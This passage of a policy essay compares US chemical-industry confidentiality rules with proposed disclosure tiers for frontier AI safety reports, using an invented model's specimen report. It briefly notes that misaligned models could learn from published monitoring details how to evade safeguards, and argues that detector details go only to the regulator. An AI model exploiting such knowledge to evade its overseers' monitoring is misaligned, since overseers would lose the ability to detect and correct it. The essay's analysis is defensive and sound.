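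EPA backed down, but the scenarios could still have ended up online. *The Clean Air Act's Federal Terrorist Assistance Program* (1999), from the free-market think tank CEI, reports that the Justice Department thought EPA would have to release them under the Freedom of Information Act. Activists had warned that they would request the scenarios and post them. Oakley, Murphy and colleagues, writing for library and civil liberties groups, urged Congress not to create a new exception to the act, and asked for a full hearing with journalists and affected communities if it tried. Congress did limit access, in a law that President Clinton signed on August 5, 1999 (summarised in EPA's *Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act*, 1999).

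eCFR's *Distribution of Off-Site Consequence Analysis Information* (2000), a federal regulation, requires at least 50 reading rooms around the country. Anyone who shows government photo identification and signs in can read paper copies of the scenarios for up to ten facilities a month, wherever those facilities are. Beyond those ten, they can read about every facility in the emergency planning district where they live or work, and any facility elsewhere whose worst accident could reach that district. EPA tells visitors that they may take notes but may not photocopy or remove anything.

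People who never visit a reading room get less detail. EPA's online database includes the wind speed and safety equipment a plant assumed, but not how far the cloud could travel. People can look up their address to learn whether they might be inside a danger zone and where to find out more. Local emergency committees may also let anyone read the local scenarios, without checking identification or keeping records.

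Officials can describe a scenario to the public, in speech or writing, if they don't reproduce the relevant sections of the plan or EPA's database. They can face criminal charges for releasing that material, or a ranking of facilities based on it, without authority.

The chemical industry was content with this arrangement, and a spokesman for the American Chemistry Council told Multinational Monitor that all the data should be available, and were available through the reading rooms. A reader could look up any one facility, but at ten a month, copying the details by hand, would need ten years to get through 1,200. The limit makes it very hard for a journalist to find out which companies run the most dangerous plants. It does little to stop a terrorist who has already chosen a target and needs only one visit, although having to show identification may deter some. The same limits still apply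 in 55 federal reading rooms, according to PolicyRisk's *EPA Seeks to Renew Chemical Accident Data Reporting Rules*.

A monthly limit would be even less useful for frontier AI, because so few frontier models exist that ten reports a month might cover nearly all of them. The address lookup is a better idea to borrow. A hospital could look up the version of a model it uses on the regulator's website and see whether that version has an unresolved safety problem and whom to contact.

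### Emergency access for doctors and nurses

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) requires employers to keep a safety data sheet for each hazardous chemical. A manufacturer can leave the name of a trade secret ingredient off the sheet, but it must still describe the ingredient's effects on people and disclose that it withheld the name.

Suppose a worker inhales vapour from a mixture and collapses. Under the current rule, which ILPI reproduces, the treating clinician decides whether this is a medical emergency and whether treatment requires the ingredient's name. If both are true, the company must reveal the name immediately. It can ask for a written statement of need and a confidentiality agreement only afterwards, "as soon as circumstances permit". Oregon OSHA's *1910.1200 Hazard Communication* (2024) compares the old and new texts and shows that the rule, which used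 to give this right to physicians and nurses, now covers other licensed health professionals too.

The Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act of 1986 gives doctors and nurses a similar right when they treat people exposed to chemicals from a facility the act covers. The US Code's *Provision of information to health professionals, doctors, and nurses* (2013) also lets a local government's health staff obtain a secret chemical name before anyone falls ill, for example to measure a neighbourhood's exposure. They have to sign a confidentiality agreement first.

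Releasing the chemical's name before any paperwork is sensible because a delay could kill the patient, and few doctors have any other use for a solvent recipe. The company also has some protection. *Trade Secrets*, a guide from Louisiana State University, explains that clinicians may pass on the name only as far as treatment requires. In most states, it is illegal for them to reveal it more widely, even if they have signed nothing.

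OSHA's rule is much stricter when there is no emergency. A health professional, worker or worker's representative must request the chemical's name in writing, describe the health need and explain why information about the chemical's effects and how to treat them would not be enough. They must also agree to use the name only for that purpose. A company that refuses has 30 days to give its reasons in writing, with evidence that the name is a trade secret and an explanation of what other information could meet the need.

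The person who asked can then take the refusal to OSHA. Even if the secret is genuine, OSHA can cite the company if the person has a legitimate health need and can keep the chemical's name confidential. The confidentiality agreement can't stop anyone from giving the name to OSHA, but they must tell the company before or when they do. Nobody can use the rule to obtain a secret manufacturing process. That exception hardly affects doctors, because treating a chemical burn depends on what the substance is, not how it was made.

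The rule also limits how vague a company can be. Under a 2024 OSHA amendment, a company that withholds an ingredient's exact concentration must give the narrowest applicable range from a list of 13. An ingredient that makes up 12% of a product would be listed as "7% to 13%", because the other range that includes 12%, "10% to 30%", is wider. Manufacturers have until November 2027 to apply the changes to mixtures.

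### State officials and the federal chemical files

For 40 years the Toxic Substances Control Act let EPA share confidential files with other federal agencies and its contractors, but generally not with state regulators. *Chemical Regulation* (2005), a report from Congress's audit office, GAO, found that about 95% of companies' notices for new chemicals contained information they claimed was confidential. A state official planning for a fire at a chemical plant might therefore have been unable to see what EPA knew about the substances inside.

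EPA got around the restriction by hiring state agencies as contractors. In the autumn of 1995 it hired environmental agencies from Illinois, New York, Georgia and Wisconsin, according to EPA's *Access to Confidential Business Information by Contractors* (1996). Their job was to read the confidential files and judge how useful they would be to their own programmes.

EPA's *Access to Confidential Business Information by Illinois Environmental Protection Agency* (1995) lists the conditions for the state's access. Staff had to sign nondisclosure agreements and attend a security briefing, and EPA had to inspect the state's office before any files arrived. The state had to return everything when its access ended. Access was to last 60 days, or 120 with an extension, but the federal government shut down for much of that time, so EPA added another 60 days.

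According to GAO, Illinois regulators found the toxicity information useful for deciding which chemicals to include in emergency plans, so that responders would know about highly toxic substances at a site. They also found possible violations of state law, including companies that had reported information to EPA but had not reported it to Illinois, as state law required them to do. They could find these only by comparing the federal files with their own. GAO doesn't say how many chemicals or companies were involved, so it's hard to tell how much the state gained.

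EPA told GAO that states had not pushed very hard for confidential files in recent years and might no longer consider them a high priority. But this is weak evidence that the files weren't useful, since the law generally kept states from seeing them and officials could hardly know what they contained. Denison (2010) recounts that state officials were still complaining about their exclusion in 2010. Chemical companies had worried about costs and leaks, but their representatives told GAO that they would accept sharing if the states had adequate safeguards.

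Congress gave states a right of access in 2016. Under EPA's *Access to Toxic Substances Control Act Confidential Business Information* (2018), a state must show that it needs the information to administer or enforce a law, and that it can protect the files about as well as EPA does. EPA expects the state to train its staff, keep a list of who has access and be able to punish leaks. A state can get its safeguards approved in advance and then send only a short request when it wants a particular file. EPA must give the company 15 days' notice before handing the file over.

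Denison (2018) objected in *EDF comments fault EPA for deviating from the law* that EPA's proposed procedures for states and health professionals departed from what Congress had required. EPA's *Guidance for Requesting Access to Confidential Business Information* now lists separate instructions for governments, health professionals and emergency responders.

California's SB 53 does not clearly let the state send a developer's incident report to New York's new office, and neither state has a right to see what the developer told the EU. A developer could describe the same incident differently to each regulator without anyone noticing. A state AI law should therefore let regulators exchange confidential reports once they have agreed on common safeguards.

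### Terms for readers outside the regulator

The chemical rules grant access based on what people can do with the information. A resident can press a plant to make changes, a doctor can treat a patient and a planner can prepare for a fire. For frontier AI, the vetted tier could include public health and cybersecurity agencies, organisations that use the model where a failure could injure people, and independent researchers with a specific safety project. The regulator should approve them in advance, because vetting them during an incident could delay their access. It should also exclude anyone who works for a competing developer. Visitors to the reading rooms don't have to disclose their employer, presumably because Congress was worried about terrorists rather than competitors.

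Vetted readers will do the public little good if they can't say anything about what they read. They should be free to publish their own conclusions, for example that the evidence does not support the developer's claim that a model is safe, but not attack prompts or method information. They should also be free to take any concern to the regulator, as OSHA's rule allows. But OSHA's requirement to tell the company at the same time would be a mistake for AI, because it would give a developer suspected of falsifying a test time to hide the evidence.

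An emergency should override most of these limits. Suppose criminals are using a frontier model to attack a hospital's computers, and the hospital's security team needs to know how the criminals got past the model's safeguards and what it has probably produced for them. If AI law followed the medical rule, the security team would decide whether there was an emergency, and the developer would have to answer at once and deal with the paperwork later. An attacker could pretend to be the security team, so the developer would need a way to verify who is asking. Companies can check the licences of doctors and nurses. For security teams, the AI regulator would need to keep a register of approved response teams, with contact details the developer can use to call them back. The training recipe would remain secret, because the team doesn't need it to stop the attack.

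The regulator should record who opened which part of a report and when. These records would help it trace a leak and see whether anyone was reading the reports. But a list of readers is sensitive too. The federal reading rooms keep their sign-in sheets for no more than three years, and generally may not index them by name. If an AI developer could see which researchers had read about its failures, it might refuse to work with them again. Notifying the company can cause similar trouble, since a developer given 15 days' warning could infer that a state attorney general had begun investigating it. The regulator could instead notify developers when it approves a new organisation for access, but not each time that organisation opens a file.

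### A specimen report

The table applies these ideas to a report on Larkspur 3, an imaginary frontier model, using invented figures. The regulator and any auditor the law provides for can read every field. Vetted readers see what the public sees, plus anything listed in the second column.

| Field | Who sees more than the public | Reason | What the public reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability test scores | Regulator: scores for each narrow topic | Overall scores are hazard information, but a breakdown shows attackers where the model is most helpful | "61% on a practical virology test with safeguards off. Our danger threshold is 70%." |
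| Test methods | Vetted readers: the full procedure. Regulator: questions and answers | Readers need the procedure to judge a score, but the answers could teach misuse | The test's name, who ran it, how long they spent and how many attempts they made |
| Safeguard failure rates | Regulator: rates for each narrow topic and the prompts that worked | Attackers could use the gaps | "Expert testers obtained harmful answers in 3% of 4,000 attempts on biology and chemistry." |
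| Incidents | Vetted readers: a technical account once the flaw is fixed. Regulator: full logs | Logs can contain personal details and open flaws | What the model did, the harm, the dates and the remedy |
| Internal uses | Vetted readers: each type of task and how long the model works unsupervised. Regulator: detailed workflows | Weak oversight is a hazard, but the design of a workflow is a method | "The model writes code and training data. Experts review 25% to 50% of changes to the training process." |
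| Training compute | Regulator: the exact figure | Competitors could use it to estimate how efficient the training was | "Between 10^26 and 5 × 10^26 operations." |
| Training techniques | Regulator: details on request, read at the developer's office | These are often the most valuable secrets and are seldom needed to judge a hazard | The general type of training, and any known effect on safety |
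| Data sources | Regulator: the exact mixture, on request | The combination can be a trade secret, but the kinds of source are familiar | The kinds of source, and whether the developer removed dangerous biological material |
| Weight security | Regulator: the full description, read at the developer's office | It would help thieves | The security standard the developer follows, the date of the last outside test and whether serious weaknesses remain |
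| Risk conclusions | Nobody, because the public sees everything | People need to know what the developer is claiming | The full conclusion, including the developer's remaining doubts |

The public sees an exact virology score because a range such as "50% to 75%" would hide whether the model had crossed the 70% threshold. Where the public gets a range instead, the regulator should set the available ranges in advance, as OSHA did for concentrations. Otherwise a developer could choose one too wide to be useful, for example by reporting that experts review "5% to 95%" of changes to its training process.

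Some fields reveal more together than separately. For example, a big jump in scores with little extra compute suggests a new training technique. In that case it is better to keep the score exact and give a wider range for compute, because the public learns more about the danger from the score.

The public version of the weight security field unavoidably contains little detail. A statement that no serious weaknesses remain is only as reliable as the last test, and outsiders can't check it. So the public has to rely on the regulator to visit the developer and read the full description.

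### How recent proposals would change the table

Charnock and colleagues recommend a similar division for models that developers use internally. The public would get a high-level report, while regulators or trusted third parties would get the details in confidence. They give priority to four disclosures that they think offer significant benefits at little cost to developers:

- which worrying behaviours the developer monitors, and how it plans to respond to them
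- how the capabilities of its internal models differ from those of its public ones
- what safeguards it applies to internal models
- what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and how

The specimen covers human review but should also have a field for the capability gap between internal and public models, because an unreleased model may be much better at hacking than any public model. A developer could tell the public that the gap exists without revealing which technique produced it.

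The specimen should also cover monitoring, but publishing those details is riskier than their place on the priority list suggests. Charnock and colleagues themselves warn that details of safeguards could help misaligned models evade them. Developers train models on text from the web, so a future model could learn from a published report how its developer watches for bad behaviour. The public version could name the behaviours and the planned responses, with details of how the detectors work going only to the regulator.

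Charnock and colleagues would probably publish more about training than the table does. They distinguish alignment practices, which shape how a model behaves, from safeguards, which catch violations by users or the model. Describing alignment practices generally doesn't expose a specific weakness. For example, a developer that trains a model to follow written principles could safely publish those principles, even if some details of the training remained a trade secret.

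The biggest disagreement is about who sorts the information. Charnock and colleagues would leave this to developers until the risks of disclosure are clearer, though they hope future work will specify what belongs in each tier. That is reasonable for voluntary reports, but a mandatory system needs at least a default tier for each field. Experience with chemical studies suggests that companies will otherwise put too much in the confidential tiers. The regulator could move a field to another tier when a developer shows that the default would do harm.

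The argument for confidentiality is stronger for internal governance. Charnock and colleagues note METR's warning that pressure to publish could discourage developers from examining their own practices closely. A developer might skip an internal review if it expected the criticisms to appear in the press. The regulator could therefore receive these reviews in confidence while the public learned only that they had taken place and whether the developer had fixed any serious problems.

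Proposals also differ on when to report. Charnock and colleagues want a new report after any significant change in how a developer uses its internal models or every 90 days, whichever comes first. They also describe a proposal by Delaney and colleagues (2026) at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. Under that proposal, developers would update their reports whenever something invalidated their published safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The length of a report would depend on how much capability or risk had increased. If a system had barely changed, the developer could then use its quarterly report mostly to confirm the previous one.

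This would save developers work, but it relies on them to notice when their own safety case no longer holds. Charnock and colleagues would add a check by requiring a report on any new use in sensitive work, such as AI research, even if the developer thinks the existing safety case covers it. Neither approach settles when to inform the public. If public reports appear only after major changes, competitors can infer from the timing that a change has happened. It would be safer to tell the regulator promptly and publish the summary on a fixed date, unless the change creates an urgent danger.

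*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) starts from a stronger presumption of openness. It proposes a code for safety research that journals, funders and laboratories could apply. The code includes a four-level disclosure ladder, meant to reconcile transparency with commercial confidentiality and the danger that some findings could help people do harm. It also sets out a procedure for ruling on dangerous information, a decision Charnock and colleagues would leave to developers for now.

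Navaie argues that safety research needs full transparency about methods because others must be able to challenge safety claims. A pilot study of ten AI alignment papers found that none cited an independent replication, outside audit or external attempt to break its central claim, although nine discussed their limitations. Only one person assessed the papers, so the study can't give a precise rate, but it suggests that independent checking is uncommon.

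By this standard, the specimen withholds too much about test methods. The scoring rules, test instructions and tools available to the model usually reveal little about how the developer built the model, and other researchers need them to repeat the work. Most of the procedure could therefore move from the vetted tier to the public one. The questions and harmful answers would stay with the regulator, along with any part of the procedure that would help someone misuse the model.

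## Making companies justify secrecy claims, and checking them

Giving each field of a safety report a default disclosure tier determines much of what the public will see. But a developer can still keep a hazard secret by describing it as a method, or redact a whole page to protect one sentence. SB 53 lets developers decide what to redact, much as American chemical law let companies decide for 40 years. Congress then required companies to justify most secrecy claims when they file them, and the EPA to rule on many of those claims within 90 days.

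### Forty years of unchecked claims

Under the original Toxic Substances Control Act, a company often only had to tick a box to make information confidential. EPA then had to protect the information unless it challenged the claim and won. Most notices for new chemicals contained a confidentiality claim, but an EPA official told GAO in 2005 that the agency challenged only about 14 claims a year. Companies withdrew nearly all of the claims that EPA challenged.

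EPA picked the claims it most suspected, mainly ones covering health and safety studies, which the law already barred companies from keeping secret. The results therefore don't show that nearly all secrecy claims were false. GAO later concluded that nobody knew how many claims were warranted, because EPA had not routinely challenged them.

Better evidence comes from a 1992 study that EPA commissioned from Hampshire Research Associates, a consultancy with access to the agency's internal records for 1979 to 1990. According to the summary in *Worse than we thought* (Denison, 2010), companies claimed confidentiality for at least half of everything they submitted under the act, including more than 20% of health and safety studies.

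In 1990 EPA challenged every secrecy claim in a batch of health and safety submissions, and in each case the company withdrew or narrowed its claim. One company had hidden its name and the name of a chemical in a notice of substantial risk. When EPA asked why, the company gave a reason that had to do with protecting its reputation, not a trade secret. It said that the health effect was "highly unusual" and that it wanted to avoid "premature and possibly unnecessary concern" while it did more research.

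The study also suggests that companies claim secrecy more often when it is easy. Until 1982, EPA required companies to submit written reasons and evidence with any secrecy claim about a new chemical. About 70% of new-chemical notices then kept the chemical's name secret. After EPA dropped the requirement, the share rose to 92% by 1990. Companies were probably also learning that EPA seldom objected. The share of substantial-risk notices containing secrecy claims rose from about 15–18% in the mid-1980s to 48% in 1990, and the 1982 change can't explain that rise because it concerned new chemicals.

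Challenging a claim took far more work than making one. EPA had to ask the company for its reasons, assess them and ask for its consent to publish. If the company refused, staff had to persuade the agency's lawyers to issue a formal denial and then wait 30 days, during which the company could sue. EPA employees could face criminal charges for wrongly releasing confidential information, but a company faced no penalty for a false claim. Denison describes a vicious circle in which EPA received so many claims that it could review only a few, and the lack of review encouraged more claims.

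### What a company must file

In June 2016 Congress amended the act. Suppose a company already sells a new ingredient for paint and wants to keep the ingredient's name secret. It now has to make the claim when it files the information, and certify four things, which EDF (2020) quotes from the statute:

- it has taken reasonable measures to keep the information confidential
- no other federal law requires the information to be public
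- it has a reasonable basis to conclude that disclosure would probably cause substantial harm to its competitive position
- it has a reasonable basis to believe that others could not readily discover the information by reverse engineering

These are close to the legal test for a trade secret, but the company has to address each part separately instead of asserting that the information is a trade secret.

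The company must also answer questions in writing. EPA's *Confidential Business Information Claims Under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)* (2023), the rule that sets out the current procedure, requires the company to address any public disclosure of the information, including in a patent. If it ignores a patent, EPA is more likely to reject the claim. Some commenters on the draft rule wanted EPA to use a question from one of its existing forms, which requires a company to explain how a competitor could use the information and how disclosure would cause the harm. EPA kept its own wording, but that question would suit an AI law well, because describing what a competitor would do with the failure rate of another company's safeguards is much harder than claiming that disclosure would be harmful.

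The company provides a redacted public copy and a generic name to stand in for the secret one. If EPA agrees to keep the name secret, it assigns the chemical a unique identifier and attaches it to the other information it holds on that chemical. Readers can then tell that two studies concern the same chemical without learning what it is. The same method would work for unreleased AI models. If a developer reports a test in March and an incident in May, the identifier would show whether both involved the same model.

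EPA lets companies claim some kinds of information as confidential without substantiation. Its *CBI Claim Expiration* lists the exempt categories, which include manufacturing processes, sales information, the names of suppliers and customers, the full composition of mixtures and exact production volumes. EPA doesn't routinely review these claims, and they don't expire. The exemption saves effort on information that is nearly always commercially sensitive, and an AI law could treat training techniques and exact data mixtures in the same way. But the categories need tight definitions, because any passage a company can fit into one of them avoids substantiation, routine review and expiration.

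A claim for a chemical's name is also exempt from substantiation before the chemical goes on sale. A new claim after that needs substantiation, but EPA decided in 2023 that the law doesn't require it to revisit the earlier one. An AI law should avoid that gap by ending secrecy claims about an unreleased model when the developer releases it. The developer could then make a new claim for anything that still needed protection.

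EPA estimated that the 2023 rule would cost companies about $273,000 altogether in its first year and $46,000 in each later year. Those figures cover only what the rule added to existing duties, so they understate the full cost of substantiation, but they are very small for an industry of that size.

### How EPA rules on a claim

EPA first checks that the claim is complete. EPA's *Deficient TSCA CBI Submissions* explains that companies often justify keeping a chemical's name secret but forget to justify their other redactions. The company gets ten business days to correct the claim, after which EPA may deny it. Some commenters wanted EPA to publish the information as soon as a company filed an incomplete claim. EPA replied that this would lead to long lawsuits, and it was probably right, because a court would be reluctant to let a company lose a real secret over a clerical mistake.

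EPA must rule within 90 days on every claim that a chemical's name is confidential if the chemical has been on sale. It must also rule on a representative sample of at least 25% of the other claims that aren't exempt. EPA generally does this by reviewing every fourth submission that contains such claims.

The reviewer considers the company's reasons, the law and any relevant earlier rulings, but judges each claim in its own context. For example, EPA might let a company hide its name in a warning about a chemical that nobody sells yet, but not in a routine report on a chemical that the company is widely known to make. If EPA denies a claim, it must explain why in writing and normally wait 30 days before publishing the information. During that time, the company can sue in federal district court.

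An outsider who doubts a secrecy claim can request the information under the Freedom of Information Act, which leads EPA to review the claim even if it was not in the sample. California exempts AI incident reports from its public records law, so the state should give outsiders another way to ask for a ruling.

Lawsuits can still delay access for years. EDF sued EPA in March 2020, and the court ordered the agency to produce about 84 unredacted new-chemical notices by March 23, 2026, under an order restricting who could see them. According to Steptoe's *EPA Prepares for TSCA CBI Sunset Amid Industry Concerns and Litigation* (2026), the chemical company Arkema then sued to keep its notices out of the case. EPA missed the deadline and asked the court to suspend the production order. Arkema objected even though its notices would have been disclosed confidentially in the lawsuit rather than published,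 so promising confidentiality doesn't always prevent litigation.

### What EPA's reviews have found

The table gives cumulative figures since June 2016 from two versions of EPA's *Statistics for the TSCA CBI Review Program*. A case is usually one submission, or one chemical within a submission, and can contain several claims.

| Cases | To October 1, 2024 | To April 1, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All reviewed claims approved | 6,333 | 6,483 |
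| All reviewed claims denied | 2,846 | 3,042 |
| Some approved, some denied | 1,050 | 1,168 |
| Closed without a ruling | 5,841 | 6,814 |
| Pending, as EPA reports it | 7,121 | 17,364 |
| Total, as EPA reports it | 23,079 | 25,027 |

By April 2025, EPA had made 10,693 final determinations on companies' secrecy claims. It approved everything the company claimed in 61% of them, denied everything in 28%, and approved part and denied part in the other 11%. EPA therefore rejected at least part of what the company wanted in about two out of five cases it decided. Companies had withdrawn all their claims in another 573 cases, which EPA counts among those closed without a ruling.

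The figure of 17,364 pending cases is almost certainly wrong, because it makes the categories add up to 34,871, nearly 10,000 more than EPA's total. Subtracting the finished cases from EPA's total leaves 7,520, which is close to the 7,121 that EPA reported as pending six months earlier. Someone may have entered the wrong count, since 17,364 is suspiciously close to 17,507, the number of cases EPA had finished.

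Even 7,520 cases is a serious backlog for an agency with a 90-day deadline. EPA finished about 1,440 cases in the six months between the two tables, while about 1,950 new ones arrived. At that pace, it would need more than two and a half years to clear the backlog even if companies stopped filing. Computer problems also slowed EPA's separate review of older claims for chemical names, so it sent out final determinations on only 254 of 520 chemicals in 2024.

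A secrecy claim stands even if the regulator misses its deadline for reviewing it, so delay favours the company. This is defensible, because a company could otherwise permanently lose a secret when an official was slow. But a regulator with too few staff then leaves most claims in force without reviewing them. An AI regulator should have to publish a list of overdue claims, with the developer's name and the age of each claim, so that legislators can see when it needs more reviewers.

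EPA's table doesn't separate denials for faulty paperwork from denials of information that wasn't really secret. A company that forgot to provide a generic name may still have had a legitimate secret. EPA publishes a spreadsheet with a brief reason for each determination, which a researcher could use to try to count the procedural denials. Until someone does, the 28% denial rate is poor evidence of how often companies make unfounded claims.

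The approval rate was much higher at first. In December 2019 EPA published its first 667 determinations, and it had approved all the claims in 91% of them. Some of the later fall may come from a change in August 2021, when EPA began counting most submissions about several chemicals as several cases, so one badly prepared submission can now produce many denials.

The early approvals were also less reliable than they looked. Denison, in *EPA still has a very long way to go on transparency*, found that EPA gave the same one-sentence reason for 608 of them: the substantiation "adequately supported all CBI claims". EPA approved every claim in one application even though the public version of an eight-page safety data sheet was a single blank page. A court had ordered EPA in April 2019 to consider whether competitors could discover a chemical's name by reverse engineering, but none of the published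 reasons mentioned this.

An earlier study, *No justification* (Schwarz and Denison, 2018), examined the public files on about 70 new chemicals and reported that companies' substantiations of their secrecy claims were often weak or missing. Schwarz and Denison both worked for EDF, but readers can recognize a blank page as over-redacted without sharing the group's reading of the law.

An AI regulator should publish a specific reason for each ruling on a secrecy claim. For instance, if it let a developer withhold a compute figure, it could explain how competitors would use the figure and confirm that the developer had not published it elsewhere. Other developers would then see which arguments work, and outsiders could contest the regulator's reasoning.

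### Claims that expire

A secret loses value as competitors catch up. In 2005 GAO recommended that EPA make companies reassert their claims after a set period, because the agency had no way of knowing when information no longer needed protection. Chemical industry representatives did not object in principle, provided the period was long, such as five years or more. Congress chose ten years for most claims, so the first ones expired in June 2026.

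EPA must warn the company at least 60 days before a claim expires. To keep the information secret for up to ten more years, the company must apply at least 30 days before the expiration date and explain why it still needs protection. If it doesn't apply, EPA may publish the information without further notice. EPA's *TSCA CBI Claim Expiration and Extension Requests* (2026) says the agency must rule on every extension request, not just a quarter of them. If EPA is late in giving notice or ruling, the information stays secret until it does so.

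For a chemical's name, the ten years run from the first approved claim by any company, according to EPA's *Expiration and Extension of Confidential Business Information (CBI) Claims* (2026). Later filings about the same chemical don't restart the period. AI law needs the same rule. Otherwise, a developer that used the same training technique in several generations of models could renew its secrecy claim with each new report, without having to show that competitors still didn't know the technique.

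The chemical scheme's renewal rule seems too generous. Unless a secrecy claim covers a chemical's name, a company renewing it can ask EPA to rely on the reasons in its original filing. EPA is unlikely to learn from a ten-year-old explanation whether competitors have since discovered the information. Companies should have to describe what has changed when they renew a claim.

Steptoe expected several thousand submissions to reach their deadline by the end of 2027, and reported that EPA officials were "scrambling" to build the system for extensions. Companies worried that they would miss a notice because the employee who made the claim had left. Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026) notes that EPA now posts lists of expiring claims as well as notifying companies directly. It is too early to know how many claims companies will let lapse. A high number would suggest that much of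 the information kept confidential had stopped being valuable years earlier.

Ten years would be far too long for frontier AI. A secrecy claim for information about methods could last two years, with renewal if the developer shows that the information is still secret and valuable. A security redaction could end when the developer fixes the flaw. Claims also have to expire before developers are allowed to delete the records. If California added a ten-year expiry to SB 53 without changing its five-year retention rule, a developer could lawfully delete the unredacted text before anyone was entitled to read it.

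### Proof first, with a fine for frivolous claims

The Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act, which gives doctors access to secret chemical names, also created the Toxics Release Inventory. This is a public register in which factories and other facilities report how much of certain toxic chemicals they release. Companies can claim trade secrecy in these reports too, but hardly any do. Denison reports that in 1988 they made 23 claims in more than 70,000 forms, or about 0.03%.

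The 1992 study attributed this partly to five features of the right-to-know rules. A company must substantiate every claim when it makes it, and a senior official must certify it. Only narrow kinds of information are eligible, and the public version must show exactly what the company has withheld. False claims carry civil and criminal penalties. Section 325 of the act set the fine for a frivolous claim at $25,000, and the government has since raised it for inflation.

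The comparison with the Toxic Substances Control Act is somewhat unfair. The register covers chemicals the government has already put on a public list, so a company usually reveals little by admitting that it uses one. A notice for a new chemical describes something competitors may never have seen, so companies would probably make more secrecy claims about new chemicals even if the rules were identical. This difference can't plausibly explain the whole gap between 0.03% and more than 90%, but it means nobody should expect an AI law with the same five features to produce so few claims.

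These figures also don't show how much each feature contributed. Restricting what companies can claim probably had a large effect, because it is the only feature that rules out claims before anyone has to judge them. The $25,000 fine may have mattered less to large companies than having a senior official sign the claim. A fine for frivolous claims also doesn't penalize a weak claim if the company has some arguable reason for it. At a frontier developer, the executive responsible for safety should certify the claim as well as a lawyer, because the lawyer may not know whether a redacted passage describes a hazard.

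### How the SEC stopped approving redactions in advance

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, has moved in the opposite direction. Public companies must publish their important contracts but may want to hide terms such as prices or technical specifications. Before 2019, a company generally had to apply for confidential treatment by sending the SEC the unredacted text and a written justification. Staff reviewed the request before granting protection for a limited period.

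Since April 2019, a company has been able to redact such a contract without applying for permission. It must mark each gap and state on the first page that it has left information out. Under the 2019 rule, the missing terms had to be immaterial, meaning unimportant to a reasonable investor, and likely to cause competitive harm if published. The SEC later replaced the competitive harm condition with a looser requirement that the company treat the information as private or confidential.

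SEC staff still check some filings. They can ask for the unredacted contract and why the company thinks each redaction qualifies, and they can make the company refile with fewer redactions. Checking only some filings is less work for everyone than advance approval, but a company knows that an official may read what it removed.

SB 53 is closer to the current SEC system than to chemical law, but it lacks two of the SEC's protections. California has no routine procedure for staff to request the unredacted text, and SB 53's redaction clause has no materiality condition. An AI law could add one by forbidding developers to redact anything that would change a reasonable reader's view of the risk. This condition would usefully supplement a list of unprotectable facts, since nobody can list every important result in advance.

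Even with those additions, letting companies make their own redactions would be riskier for AI safety than for contracts. Investors who lose money because a company hid a material term can often sue, and their lawyers can obtain the contract. People harmed by a frontier model may have no relationship with its developer and no idea that a redacted report described the danger. Counting redactions would also be an unreliable way to judge such a system. If the number rose after a regulator stopped reviewing them in advance, some of the increase could come from companies redacting real secrets that had not previously been worth applying to protect.

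### How much work would AI claims create?

The main practical objection to reviewing claims is that it takes too many staff. EPA's backlog makes this a reasonable worry, but EPA has received about 2,850 cases a year since 2016, and there are very few frontier developers. If eight developers each published six reports a year, such as one frontier AI framework and five transparency reports, with 15 redactions in each, they would make 720 claims a year in 48 reports.

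Suppose each claim takes five hours to read, check against public sources, discuss with a technical colleague and decide. Reviewing all 720 would take 3,600 hours, or two full-time reviewers working 1,800 hours a year each. Reviewing a 25% sample would take half of one reviewer's time. These inputs are guesses, so the table shows results for a range of values.

| Assumptions | Claims a year | Reviewers for every claim | Reviewers for a 25% sample |
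|---|---|---|---|
| 8 developers, 6 reports, 15 redactions, 5 hours | 720 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 5 developers, 4 reports, 5 redactions, 3 hours | 100 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| As in the first row, but 60 redactions per report | 2,880 | 8 | 2 |
| As in the first row, but 15 hours per claim | 720 | 6 | 1.5 |
| 12 developers, 10 reports, 40 redactions, 10 hours | 4,800 | 27 | 7 |

The regulator could afford full review in every row except perhaps the last, and even 27 reviewers would cost little compared with what frontier developers spend on a single model. Hiring them might be harder, because reviewers must understand training methods well enough to tell a real secret from common practice, and developers pay such people very well.

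Developers control the number of redactions more easily than any other input. A developer could overwhelm a small office by redacting hundreds of passages separately. A fee for each claim would discourage this and help pay for the reviewers, as the 1992 study suggested for chemicals. The regulator could also treat similar passages as one claim if the same reason covers all of them.

Sampling saves money but leaves most unfounded claims in place. If 144 of the 720 claims (a fifth) were unfounded, a 25% random sample would contain about 36 of them, and the other 108 would stand. The regulator would learn that some claims were unfounded, but the public would still not have the information withheld under those 108.

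The chance of catching unfounded redactions also depends on whether the regulator samples claims or whole reports. If it randomly picks a quarter of all claims, a developer with ten unfounded redactions has about a 94% chance of having at least one examined. If it picks a quarter of all reports, and the ten redactions are in one report, the chance is only 25%. EPA's method of taking every fourth submission would also be too predictable for AI. With only 48 reports a year, a developer might work out which of its reports would be checked and make fewer unfounded claims in that one. Choosing at random after reports are filed would prevent that.

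The best compromise is probably to review every redaction in the fields that describe hazards, where an unfounded claim does the most harm, and a random quarter of those in the fields that describe methods. If a third of the 720 claims concerned hazards, the regulator would review all 240 of those and 120 of the others. That would take 1,800 hours, or one full-time reviewer.

A good claim form would speed up review by asking for specific facts. Suppose the developer of Larkspur 3, the imaginary model in the specimen report, wants to withhold its exact training compute. If the developer writes only that "disclosure would cause substantial competitive harm," the reviewer has nothing to check. It would be more useful for the developer to explain that a competitor could combine the figure with published test scores to estimate the gain from a new training technique, that only 40 employees know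 the figure, that outside estimates differ by a factor of four, and that it expects the figure to lose its value within 18 months. The reviewer could check most of these statements in an afternoon.

Disputes could take more work than the reviews. If developers appealed against rulings on 36 of the 720 claims, or one in twenty, and each appeal took officials 100 hours, the appeals would add 3,600 hours, doubling the work of full review. The regulator could reduce this by letting developers correct or narrow their claims before a final ruling, as EPA does with incomplete claims. It should still budget for lawyers from the start, because a regulator that can't afford to defend its denials will end up approving claims it believes are unfounded.

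## Inspecting in confidence, as bank supervisors do

A regulator that checks redactions still depends on what the developer chose to write down. Supervisors of large American banks are much less dependent on what a bank chooses to record, because they have staff who work inside the banks and can ask for almost any record. In return, the law keeps nearly everything they learn confidential.

### Examiners inside the bank

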